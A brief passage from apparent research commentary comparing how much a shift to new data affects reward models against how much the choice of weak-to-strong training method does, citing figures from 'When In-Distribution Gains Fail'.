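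Results for reward models suggest that moving to new data can matter more than the choice of training method. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, strong models trained on correct labels scored 5.22 points lower when the labels came from a different dataset than the test questions. That is about twice the 2.6-point difference between the best and worst of four weak-to-strong methods. The auxiliary confidence loss and naive finetuning differed by only 0.1 points.
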